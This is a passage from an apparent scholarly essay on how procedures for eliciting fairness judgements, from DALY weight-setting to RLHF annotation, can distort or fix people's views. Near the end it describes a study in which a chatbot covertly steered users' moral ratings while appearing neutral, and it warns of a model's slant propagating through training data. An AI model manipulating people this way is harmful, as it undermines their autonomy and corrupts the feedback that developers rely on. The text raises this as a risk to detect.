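A simpler approach is to ask people why they changed their minds. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the 24 members of a citizens' forum, held before and after three weekends of discussion, partly to learn how members explained their own changes of opinion. Interviews can reveal influences the researchers had not thought of. But people can explain answers they never gave, so they may also be wrong about why they changed an answer. Interviews should therefore supplement the experimental comparisons.

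No published study seems to have tested a distributive reversal before and after a discussion. Dolan and colleagues repeated the same questions instead of asking two versions of a question that draw opposite answers. Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied the choice of a principle, and Druckman and Nelson studied political framing. So we don't know whether people who talk over a reversal usually settle on one judgement, defend both or give up on both.

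The heart transplant questions would be a good place to start. Each person could privately rate the rules for who receives a heart and, on another day, the equivalent rules for who does not. After discussing both versions in a group, people would rate them again in private, knowing how their earlier answers differed. A second set of groups should discuss something unrelated. The researchers could repeat the questions a month later with lungs instead of hearts.

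### Discussion through an AI mediator

People can now exchange arguments through software without meeting. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked people in Britain to write their opinions on political questions. A language model then drafted statements that it predicted the members of each small group would support. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the leading one, and the model revised it. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

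This method reduces the pressure of a face-to-face meeting, because nobody has to disagree in person. It doesn't remove conformity, since a statement written for the whole group also suggests what the others are prepared to accept. To measure that effect, researchers could show all participants the same statement, but tell some that it is one person's opinion and others that it is their group's view.

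People can also agree on a statement without resolving a reversal. In a group discussing the health programmes described earlier, some members might favour the larger total and others the smaller gap. A mediator might propose that the health service should "help as many people as possible while paying special attention to the worst-off". Everyone could support that sentence and still disagree about which programme to choose. A person who had favoured each programme under a different question could support it too, without noticing that her answers conflict. To find out whether the mediation resolved anything, researchers would have to ask every member both original questions again, stating how many healthy years each affected group would gain or lose.

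## Whether the procedures impose a theory of fairness

A procedure meant to help people understand their own answers may also push them towards one theory of fairness, if it accepts only some answers or makes some easier to reach than others. The researcher may then mistake the result for what people thought all along.

### Two questions that had to agree

The clearest case comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. Its 1996 edition measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years. This unit multiplies the years people live with an illness by a weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, and adds the years they lose by dying early.

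Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making*, describes how a small group of health professionals set the weights at a meeting in Geneva in August 1995. They used the person trade-off, a method that asks how many people receiving one benefit would be worth as much as a given number receiving another. For each of 22 conditions, they imagined that they could afford only one of two programmes. For blindness, they answered these questions:

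- *Life extension.* Programme A gives 1,000 healthy people exactly one more year of life. Programme B gives one more year to *n* blind people. Anyone who misses out dies today. How large must *n* be for the programmes to be equally good?
- *Cure.* Programme A is the same. Programme B cures *n* blind people, who will live for exactly one year with or without the cure. How large must *n* be?

Write *n*₁ for the answer about life extension and *n*₂ for the answer about the cure. Each gives a weight *w* for blindness:

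*w* = 1 − 1,000/*n*₁ and *w* = 1,000/*n*₂

Suppose that Leila, one of the professionals, thinks a year of life counts the same whether or not the person can see. Her *n*₁ is 1,000, so the weight is 0. She also thinks that curing 3,333 people would be as good as giving 1,000 healthy people another year, which makes the weight 0.3. The protocol required her to settle on one weight, and gave her a table showing which pairs of answers matched. They match only if

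1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ = 1/1,000

| What Leila does | Life extension | Cure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her own answers | 1,000 | 3,333 | 0 and 0.3 |
| Keeps the equal worth of lives | 1,000 | No number is large enough | 0 |
| Keeps the value of the cure | 1,429 | 3,333 | 0.3 |
| Compromises | 1,100 | 11,000 | 0.09 |

Leila can keep her view that the lives count equally only by saying that curing blindness is worth nothing, and she can keep her view of the cure only by saying that a blind person's year is worth 70% of a healthy person's. The compromise in the last row, an example Fox-Rushby takes from the protocol's critics, gives up part of both views.

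Leila's answers concern different programmes, so they are not themselves a distributive reversal. But the two weights would rank some pairs of programmes in opposite orders. If a health service could give another year of life to either 1,000 blind people or 900 healthy people, a weight of 0 would favour the blind people. A weight of 0.3 would favour the healthy people, because the blind people's 1,000 years would count as 700.

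After reconciling their answers, the professionals discussed who had given the highest and lowest values and why. They could then revise their values privately, and the group's median became the weight. A facilitator challenged people about their choices throughout. The question about life extension also did not allow an *n* below 1,000, so nobody could give blind people priority.

### Was there a contradiction?

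The equation rests on an assumption about how benefits add up. Saving a blind person's life and then curing her takes her from death to full health. If the value of a benefit depends only on the change in health, the two steps together must be worth as much as saving a healthy person. In Leila's answers, saving a blind person is worth 1 and curing her is worth 0.3, for a total of 1.3, while saving a healthy person is worth only 1.

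Leila can reject the assumption without contradicting herself. She may think that people who face death have equal claims to rescue, whatever their health would be afterwards, and still prefer that any given blind person be able to see. She is then judging priority between different people when she considers life extension, and recognising that blindness makes life harder when she considers the cure.

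Mansley and Elbasha (2003), in *Preferences and person trade‐offs*, reach the same conclusion more formally. Participants heard that the two questions would reveal logical inconsistencies in their answers. Mansley and Elbasha prove that consistent, rational people need not satisfy the equation, which holds only for a particular class of views about the value of health to society. Some people who changed their answers may therefore have replaced a coherent view of their own with the one the protocol assumed.

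Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, had already objected on ethical grounds that the requirement forced people to devalue disabled lives. They had attended a training workshop in Rotterdam for European researchers where, according to Fox-Rushby, trainees learned that they were expected to value saving healthy people more highly, because equal values would imply "that being disabled is as good as being non-disabled". Arnesen and Nord proposed dropping the life-extension question.

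The workshop's organisers, Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and four colleagues, defended the measure in a published response. They wrote that the weights express how severe a condition is, without implying that disabled people's lives are worth less. If disability had no weight, they argued, the measure would show no benefit from preventing or curing it, which really would discriminate against disabled people. But they called the two questions "simply different questions" and agreed that the two need not produce the same value.

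That concession undermines the case for forcing the answers to agree, but the defence of weights is partly right, because a health service needs some way to record that curing blindness does good. The problem arises when the service uses the same weight to decide whose life to extend. With a weight of 0.3, the formula counts an extra year for a blind person as 0.7 of a year, even if the weight came only from a question about cures. Dropping the life-extension question would spare participants from having to endorse this result, but the formula would still produce it.

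Using people's answers about priority to measure how good their health is creates another problem. *QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* shows that models built this way generally violate the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose every blind person would rather have nine years with sight than ten without. Under Leila's compromise weight of 0.09, ten years without sight count as 9.1 healthy years, so the model ranks them above nine years with sight, even though everyone affected thinks they are worse.

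In 1997 Christopher Murray, who led the development of the measure, and Arnab Acharya defended it by reporting that people consistently prefer to extend healthy lives "after appropriate deliberation". If they meant deliberation under this protocol, the evidence is weak, because participants could keep giving equal priority only by denying that a cure had any value. Murray and Alan Lopez also reported correlations above 0.9 between different groups' results. But groups that use the same table and discussion method should produce similar results even if the method distorts their views.

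The study later abandoned the paired questions. For its 2010 edition, over 30,000 people in household and web surveys compared descriptions of health conditions, and some also compared the health benefits of different programmes. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.19. One likely reason is that the new surveys asked about health instead of disability, and a person can be blind and otherwise healthy.

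### Choosing without knowing who you will be

A veil-of-ignorance prompt asks people what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they were. It is meant to make people impartial, but unlike the Geneva protocol, it leaves every answer open. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019).

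One experiment used the trolley problem in which pushing one person to his death saves five. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, and said whether they would want the one person to be pushed. When they then judged the ordinary version, 38% approved of the push, compared with 24% of people who had seen only that version. The same exercise also made people more likely to favour the greater total benefit in a medical dilemma, a real donation and a question about self-driving cars.

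Behind the veil, a person has a 5/6 chance of surviving if someone pushes the person on the bridge and a 1/6 chance if nobody does. More generally, if *k* of *n* people survive, her chance is *k*/*n*. Anyone who simply wants to live will therefore choose whatever saves the most people, even if she thinks it is wrong to kill. She can reach that answer without considering whether the person on the bridge has a right not to be pushed.

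Telling people behind a veil of ignorance their odds of ending up in each position is close to Harsanyi's version of the veil, in which people have an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls refused to let people behind his veil use such probabilities. A researcher who tells people the odds therefore sides with Harsanyi on one of the points where the two theories disagree.

The veil doesn't always lead people to maximize the total. The groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, who also chose a principle without knowing their own shares, mostly wanted a guaranteed minimum income. People who dislike risk will accept a lower average to avoid the worst outcome. In York's third pair of health programmes, Programme A produces lifespans of 81 and 65 healthy years, and B produces 77 and 68. Someone equally likely to be rich or poor can expect 73 years under A and 72.5 under B, but she may choose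 B because she fears ending up with 65. Her choice then depends on how she feels about risks to her own lifespan, which may have little to do with what she thinks the rich owe the poor.

The best evidence that the veil removes partiality comes from a later article by Huang, Greene, Bazerman and two colleagues, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021). Participants considered whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger patient, who had more years to gain, or to an older one. In experiments with 414 and 1,276 people, older participants opposed favouring the younger patient when asked the ordinary question, but supported it after imagining that they might be either patient. That change is hard to explain unless self-interest had influenced their first answers.

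Self-interest can't explain the footbridge result in the same way, because the person who judges the push is not one of the six. For Huang and colleagues, being "impartial" also includes giving no extra weight to the one person whose death is most vivid. But many people object to the push because it uses someone as a means to save others, and they would object whoever the person was. If the prompt changes their minds, it has done something other than remove favouritism.

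Huang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations, including anchoring and the possibility that any exercise in probability would have the same effect, but researchers still need to separate the effect of asking people to be impartial from the effect of giving them equal odds. They could give one group the usual prompt, tell a second group that they might be anyone but that the odds are unknown, and ask a third to judge as a stranger with no ties to anybody involved. If all three groups moved equally far towards saving the greater number, partiality would be the likely cause of their earlier answers. If only the group with equal odds moved, the likely cause of the shift would be the arithmetic.

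A defender could reply that the arithmetic is what matters morally, because if all six people would have accepted the gamble in advance, none of them can reasonably complain about losing it. This may be a good argument, but the person on the bridge never accepted any gamble, and people disagree about whether it matters that he would have. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter has no reason to regard her answer behind the veil as a correction of her ordinary one.

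### When people may not treat lives equally

The Moral Machine was a website that showed people a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them which of two groups it should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest general preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

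The Moral Machine website gave people no way to say that two groups should count equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray included that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), and most participants wanted the car to ignore personal features such as age and sex.

Erlandsson found the same contrast with medical projects for women and men. A little algebra shows how much forced choice can hide. Let *y* be the share of people who want to spare the young, *t* the share who think age should not matter, and *b* the share of this second group who pick the young when they have to choose. The survey then records

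*y* + *t* × *b*

in favour of the young. Suppose that 15% want to spare the young, 5% want to spare the old and 80% want equal treatment. If four in five of those who want equal treatment pick the young, the survey reports 15 + 64 = 79% support for sparing them. Depending on *b*, it could report anything from 15% to 95% without a single person having changed her view.

Although a car in this situation will hit someone, as supporters of forced choice can point out, its manufacturer can still decide that it must ignore age, for example by having it brake and stay in its lane whoever is in front of it. A German government commission recommended in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age, sex or other personal features. Equal treatment is therefore a policy people can choose, and leaving it out of the survey excludes one of the main positions in the debate.

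Forced choice is still useful when a designer has already decided that age must count and wants to know in which direction. Small preferences may also be real even if people would not want to write them into a rule. For example, someone may hope that a child survives and still think that no car should be programmed to weigh a child's life against a pensioner's.

Adding an equal option can itself bias answers. "Treat them equally" sounds fair, so it will attract some people who want to look unprejudiced and others who would rather not decide. Dolan and colleagues suspected something similar when patients in York moved towards "the same priority". Bigman and Gray found that many people reject the rankings that the Moral Machine made them give, but some of those who chose equality may have had no settled view.

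### Who decides what counts as ideal?

Some philosophers think that a person's values are best understood as what she would accept after suitable reflection. Rawls described one method, reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her judgements about cases, her general principles, or both until they fit together. Leila could have used this method to reject the equation, but under the Geneva protocol the equation was fixed and only her judgements could change.

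In Peter Railton's ideal-advisor theory, what is good for you is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want for you as you are. This explains why we can be wrong about our own good. A person may want to drink from a glass because she doesn't know that it contains petrol, but her fully informed self would want her to leave it alone. By the same reasoning, a judgement about fairness has little authority if it depends on a similar mistake.

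Being "fully informed" requires much more than knowing what is in a glass. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could know what every possible life is like and compare them all from one point of view. Some experiences depend on not having had others. An advisor who remembers wealth may be unable to grasp how poverty feels to someone who has never known anything else, yet a judgement about sharing between rich and poor may depend on knowing how it feels.

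Connie Rosati questions the advisor's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Acquiring so much information might change someone's character and interests so much that she would no longer recognise the advisor as speaking for her. If the advisor cared only about total health, Leila could fairly ask why such a different person's opinions should replace her own.

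In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith emphasises that the same person can be idealized in many ways. She could read more, live longer, argue with critics or gradually change how she thinks, and each could leave her with different values. Her present attitudes may not determine which of these is the right one. Carlsmith thinks that in such cases she may have to choose what to value, because there is no fact for her to discover.

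This problem also arises, on a smaller scale, in the experiments. York's video and interactive questionnaire both looked like ways to improve understanding, but the starting point of the questionnaire's slider may have led some people to favour the rich. If we prefer the video because its results seem more reasonable, we are using our own view of fairness to choose the procedure.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) question whether people have a consistent set of preferences to uncover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they criticise economists who treat a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and who expect to find coherent preferences once the shell's errors are removed. They imagine a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Unlimited powers of reasoning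 wouldn't necessarily change this. If he really does want cake more when he sees it first, he has made no error of logic that better reasoning would correct.

The argument also applies to distribution. A person may care more about equality when she sees one settlement and more about money when she sees two. If she has no consistent ranking behind these judgements, a procedure that produces one has created it. *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations* makes a related point about the person trade-off. A change of answer after discussion means that the first measurement was unreliable if people already had preferences, but is to be expected if they form their preferences during the discussion.

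The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right for many of the reversals described earlier. Evers and colleagues' participants judged a bonus by its points because they had not worked out what the points were worth. Telling them the dollar value assumes only that they would want to know it, not that they have a hidden, consistent self.

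A second reply is that a health service doesn't make its survey neutral by using people's first answers, because those answers are influenced by the original wording, the order of the questions and whatever people failed to notice. Sobel and Rosati's objections are also stronger against requiring complete information than against supplying one missing fact. People can understand that a programme leaves the poorest with 65 healthy years without having lived every possible life.

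So the dispute gives us a reason to prefer modest procedures to ambitious ones. One test of a step is whether people with rival theories of fairness could all accept it. Someone who wants the largest total and someone who wants the smallest gap can both agree to display the final lifespans under each programme. They would not both accept the Geneva equation or agree to treat fairness as a gamble with equal odds. The test won't settle every case, because people can also disagree about which facts matter, but it identifies the steps that most need a defence.

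### Checking for slant

Researchers can measure some kinds of slant by running a procedure in mirrored versions. Half the participants might hear the case for the larger total first and the case for equality last, while the rest hear them in the opposite order. Suppose 50% support the larger total before the debate. Support then rises to 70% among those who hear the case for the larger total last, and to 58% among those who hear the case for equality last. On average, the debate raised support by 14 percentage points, and the order added or subtracted about 6, assuming the two effects add together. Researchers who ran only one version would have found a rise of 20 or 8 points, and could not have told how much of it came from the order.

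Defaults should also vary between people. A slider can start at one end for some and at the other end for others, or at a position that doesn't count as an answer until they move it. In the Geneva exercise, researchers could have asked one group to reconcile their answers by changing the number of cures, and a second group by changing the number of lives. If the first group ended with a weight near 0 and the second with a weight near 0.3, the instruction would have determined the weight. A third group should have been free to leave both answers unchanged.

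It is harder to argue both sides equally well. Two speeches of the same length can differ in quality, and a label such as "pragmatic" can favour a speaker before the speech begins. One solution is to let committed supporters of each theory write their own case and check how the other side describes their theory. People with no stake in the study can then rate the speeches for clarity. These steps ensure only that the weaker side does not lose because of careless presentation. They won't make the arguments equally strong, nor should they, since one theory may have better arguments.

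Procedures should record answers such as "equally good", "choose by lottery", "I don't know" and "I refuse to rank these people" separately. A person who wants a lottery thinks the people have equal claims and wants each of them to have a chance, while a person who doesn't know may have no view about their claims. Refusals deserve particular attention because published results can omit them. Fox-Rushby mentions Nygaard, who took part in one of the weight-setting sessions and later wrote that participants had resisted comparing some people's survival with improvements in other people's health. The published medians don't show that resistance.

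Researchers can also compare procedures that make different assumptions:

| Procedure | Assumption that may cause a slant | A contrasting version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciled person trade-offs | The values of saving and curing must add up | Let both answers stand and ask for a reason |
| Veil with equal odds | A fair choice is a good gamble for one person | Ask which affected person has the strongest complaint |
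| Forced choice | One option must be better | Offer a tie, a lottery and a refusal |
| Debate between principles | The speakers cover the serious positions | Ask people to state their own principle first |

If people choose the same division when asked about complaints and when placed behind a veil of ignorance with equal odds of being each person, we can have more confidence in the result, because the two procedures probably bias people in different directions. Asking about complaints draws attention to the worst-off person, while equal odds favour the larger total. Agreement between two veils with equal odds would be much weaker evidence.

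*Cross-national agreement on disability weights* (Schwarzinger et al., 2003) compares three methods that 232 people in England, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden used to value 15 stages of disease. One was the person trade-off. Another was a visual scale on which people marked how bad each condition was. The third was the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life someone would give up to avoid a condition. Agreement between countries was 0.56 with the person trade-off and 0.72 with the other methods, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

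The person trade-off may simply be a noisier method. Or it may have respondents judge priority between people, on which countries may really differ, while the other methods have them judge how bad a condition is. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to choose a method only because it produces more agreement, since it could do that by leaving out the question on which people disagree.

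The project also shows why researchers should record answers after every step. For severe depression, the person trade-off figure changed by 307,000 people during the panel discussion and by 2,000, in the opposite direction, when participants checked their answers for consistency. For severe asthma, the changes were 529,000 and 4,000. A few people's very large answers may account for much of this. A critic who looked only at the consistency checks would have missed the discussion, which changed the figures most. These checks were part of a different protocol from the one used in Geneva, so they don't show that forced reconciliation had little effect there.

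When procedures disagree, it helps to check whether the disagreement would change a decision. Suppose a programme would restore the sight of 1,000 people for ten years each. The benefit is equivalent to 1,900 years of full health with the 2010 weight for blindness, and 6,000 with the 1996 weight. If the alternative would add 1,500 healthy years, the programme has the larger benefit under both weights, and the health service can decide without settling which is right. If the alternative would add 4,000, the choice of weight determines who gets help, and the service should say openly which one it used and defend the view of fairness behind it.

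## Collecting distributive judgements to train AI systems

Many AI developers use human judgements to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number, its reward, and the developer trains the language model to write answers with higher rewards. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard method as fitting the reward model to everyone's pooled judgements.

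Some developers ask annotators to score a single answer (separate evaluation) instead of choosing between two (joint evaluation). Joint evaluation is also a forced choice if the annotator can't call the answers equal. If the answers recommend who should get a treatment or a grant, the annotators are making distributive judgements, even if the developer only asked which answer is better.

### From choices to rewards

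Developers usually convert choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that someone chooses A is

P(A) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

It follows that the gap between the rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[P(A) / P(B)]

In Erlandsson's experiment about treating adults with COVID-19, 113 people chose to treat three unidentified patients and 17 chose to treat one identified patient. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn a reward gap of ln(113/17), or about 1.9. But people who rated the projects separately gave them 60 and 56 out of 100. A reward model fitted to those ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would learn rewards of 0.60 and 0.56, a gap of 0.04. The two gaps are on different scales, so we can't compare them directly. Still, the developer's choice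 of format determines what the system will aim for, because a system trained on the choices would firmly recommend treating the three patients, while one trained on the separate ratings would score the two projects almost equally.

The gap also reflects how many people agree more than how much they care. If all 130 people had chosen the three patients, the formula would give an infinite gap, even if each person preferred them only very slightly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, and reports a prediction error 56% smaller than with ordinary choices. That test used general questions, such as one about common data structures. For questions of distribution, willingness to pay would give rich annotators more influence, and the offers for mammals and farm workers show that judgements expressed in money can reverse too.

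A single reward for each allocation can't represent a reversal. Suppose 100 people answer two questions about the same pair of allocations, A and B, and 80 favour A under the first question while 80 favour B under the second. If the developer pools the 200 answers, each allocation wins 100 times and the gap between their rewards is zero. The system learns to treat A and B as equally good, though the answers to neither question were evenly split. If the reward can depend on the question as well as the allocation, the gap is 1.4 in favour of A under the first question and 1.4 in favour of B under the second, and the developer can at least see the conflict.

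### How stable the answers are

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) provided early evidence that ratings and comparisons produce different training data. Thirteen people rated single answers to everyday instructions from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs.

The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Different people used each format, and people disagree even when the format is the same. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives about 63% agreement between the two formats, so ordinary disagreement between people could explain much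 of the result. It may not explain all of it, because combining several people's answers should remove some of that disagreement.

The format also affected how good the trained systems looked. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-outdated language model. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and people then judged the picks against a reference system's answers. When people compared answers in pairs, the comparison-based model raised the success rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based model by 5.3. When people scored answers singly, the comparison-based model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-based model by 5. A developer who tests a system in the same format used to collect its training data may therefore never notice that the format affects the results.

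The best evidence on the stability of distributive judgements comes from research on kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 cases were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Their answers to easy cases hardly ever changed. In the three hard cases, people gave the answer they chose less often 12% to 14% of the time.

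In one hard case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. From the average and spread of people's stability, we can estimate that a person asked about this case twice would give different answers about one time in five. If people in a survey judged the case once in each of two formats, 20% of them could therefore reverse their answer even if the format had no effect.

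Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person might reasonably choose differently on different days. But pooling the choices would hide how firm most people were. Patient A received 52.9% of all the choices in this case, which makes the reward gap only 0.12. Yet on average people stuck to their own favourite 86% of the time, so the near-even split came more from disagreement between people than from indifference.

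A list of choices also leaves out people's doubts and changes of mind, which interviews can reveal. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain their decisions about allocating kidneys. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. One said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should be irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information might change their judgements.

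Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit the usual statistical model, in which each feature adds a fixed number of points. One person cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, whereas a fixed weight per dependent would count the second as much as the first. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds such rules into models of kidney allocation choices and reports high accuracy. This should help if the choices reflect what people value, but if being forced to choose has distorted them, a more accurate model will reproduce the distortion more closely.

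### Scores and choices from model judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and most recent studies comparing pairwise judgements with separate scores concern these model judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant features that the judge favoured to some answers. Preferences between pairs flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. They still picked winners when they compared the answers, but often picked a different one when asked again.

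These results favour separate scores, but *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that such scores can miss preferences. One judge of recorded speech gave a recording the same score after the researchers made it louder, yet preferred the louder version 59% of the time in direct comparisons. Near-equal scores are therefore weak evidence of indifference. But loudness is no reason to think an answer is better, so the preference was probably a bias, and a format's ability to detect a preference does not show that the preference deserves any weight.

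Human annotators have similar trouble. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified people were often inconsistent when they compared complex answers, especially in the harder part of the test, and that some of their preferences were circular.

None of these four studies was about dividing anything between people. They support general warnings about formats, but can't show which format comes closer to a considered judgement of fairness. Unlike an irrelevant feature, the wish for an equal split may deserve the judge's attention.

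*Fair Like Us?* (2026) tested judgements of distribution by asking language models, each in the role of someone receiving a share, whether an allocation was fair. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees didn't change the general pattern of judgements, but changing the question changed the reasons behind them. With full information, the models reasoned from their own payoff when the question asked for a comparison. When it asked about a threshold, they applied proportionality, the standard that each person should get at least an equal share by their own valuation. The choice of question can therefore affect the reasoning a developer collects from models, as it can with people.

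### Building a survival test into data collection

A developer could test whether reversals survive before training on them. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Ask each person about the same allocations in both formats, on different days and in random order. Always allow ties, lotteries, "I don't know" and refusals.
2. Repeat some questions in the same format, to measure how often answers change by themselves.
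3. Show each person both answers and say that they differ. Let a comparison group review its answers without being told.
4. Display what every affected person gets under each option, check that the respondent has understood it, and give the best case for each side in random order.
5. Let people change either answer, both or neither, and ask for a reason.
6. Ask again several weeks later, with new amounts.
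7. Store the original answers, the revised answers, the reasons and the exact wording that each person saw.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) offers a model for the second step. Participants judged the same six kidney cases twice in every session. If someone's answers vary as much within an hour as between weeks, there is little reason to say their values have changed.

Quickly asking people to confirm their choice can't replace the third and fourth steps. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, a window showed people which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in under 2% of trials on the repeated cases, even though their answers to the hard cases varied much more than that from one occasion to the next.

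What the developer should train on depends on how the test turns out:

| Result | What the developer could train on |
|---|---|
| The person settles on A or on B | That preference, whichever format the system later meets |
| The person keeps both and gives a reason | Both preferences, each with the question or role it depends on |
| The person keeps both without a reason | Both answers, marked as unresolved, with no overall ranking |
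| The person withdraws both | No preference, so that the system explains the trade-off and leaves the decision open |

Someone who would treat his sister before three strangers, but would tell a health official to treat the strangers first, belongs in the second row. A system trained on his answers should take into account whether it is advising a brother or an official.

Allowing ties achieves little if the developer then discards them. Bansal and colleagues removed tied pairs before fitting their comparison-based reward model because its formula can't use them. Suppose 80 people call two allocations equal, 15 prefer A and five prefer B. Without the ties, the model's scores for A and B differ by ln(15/5), or 1.1, and it predicts that 75% of people would choose A. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the difference is ln(55/45), or 0.2, and the prediction falls to 55%. Half votes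 still treat someone who is convinced that two people have equal claims like someone choosing at random, so the developer should also keep the number of ties.

A simpler approach is to remove people who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations don't express real preferences. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their data concerned harm, but the size of the change shows how much majority verdicts can depend on which annotators are kept. In a distributive survey, the filter would remove everyone whose reversal might survive, before anyone had asked them about it. It might also remove more people from some groups than others, as the quality checks in the Dutch health survey did.

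### Cost and the choice of explainer

The procedure would be expensive. Bansal and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 6,000 human judgements, or 17 cents each. Keswani and colleagues paid each person they interviewed at least $20, and each interview covered three pairs of patients, so they paid at least nearly $7 per pair. The interviews also covered other topics, but judgements with explanation and reasons clearly cost many times more than clicks. People also drop out of studies with repeated sessions. Only 29 of the 82 people who joined Boerstler and colleagues' larger study answered everything, and those who stay may be unusually patient.

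Since people's answers to easy cases barely change, the developer could use the full procedure only for hard ones. A pilot survey that gives everyone the same cases in random order would be a safer way to find these than active learning, in which software chooses each person's next question from her earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that active learning assumes stable preferences that don't depend on the order of questions. If the format produced a person's first answer, the software would still use that answer to choose her later questions.

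Supporters of each view could write the explanation for it, with the checks for slant described earlier, but a language model, unlike prepared text, can answer a respondent's questions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) both use a language model to help people clarify their values through dialogue before training. A survival test would focus such a dialogue on a conflict between two of the person's own answers.

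The danger is that the model steers people while appearing to help them think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) instructed a chatbot to restate an event neutrally, ask for the person's reasons and offer a comparison. The chatbot then had to give considerations that favoured a chosen direction and invite a small adjustment, without openly telling the person to raise or lower her rating. Apart from the hidden direction, a fair explainer would do much the same, so a respondent could hardly tell which one she was talking to.

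If the changes last, as the title states, asking again several weeks later won't expose the steering, because someone the chatbot has persuaded will give the same answer. The developer therefore needs to compare explainers, and could do so by randomly assigning some people to see only the table of who gets what and others to talk to one of several models from different companies. If 30% of people settle on the larger total after reading the table and 60% do after talking to one of the models, the developer should examine the conversations with that model before using those people's answers. Mediators that draft statements for groups, like the one tested in Britain, need the same check.

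A company that uses its own model as the explainer also risks passing that model's slant on to the next model, because the slant would shape the answers used for training. The next model might then explain the next round of questions, and each round could look like new evidence that the public agrees with the company's models.

### Predicting corrected judgements

A developer could try to predict the outcome of the procedure instead of taking every respondent through it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose something like this for allocating kidneys. They would ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not matter, then collect choices between patients whose features conflict. Their website let people flip a coin instead of choosing. A model would learn each person's pattern of choices, and the researchers would correct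 it for ignorance, confusion and bias.

To correct people's judgements, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure how those judgements change when people learn more or face simpler cases. If they knew how order and wording affect answers, the model could predict what people would say after seeing both versions of a question. They call the method "artificial improved democracy" and acknowledge that they had not tested all of its steps.

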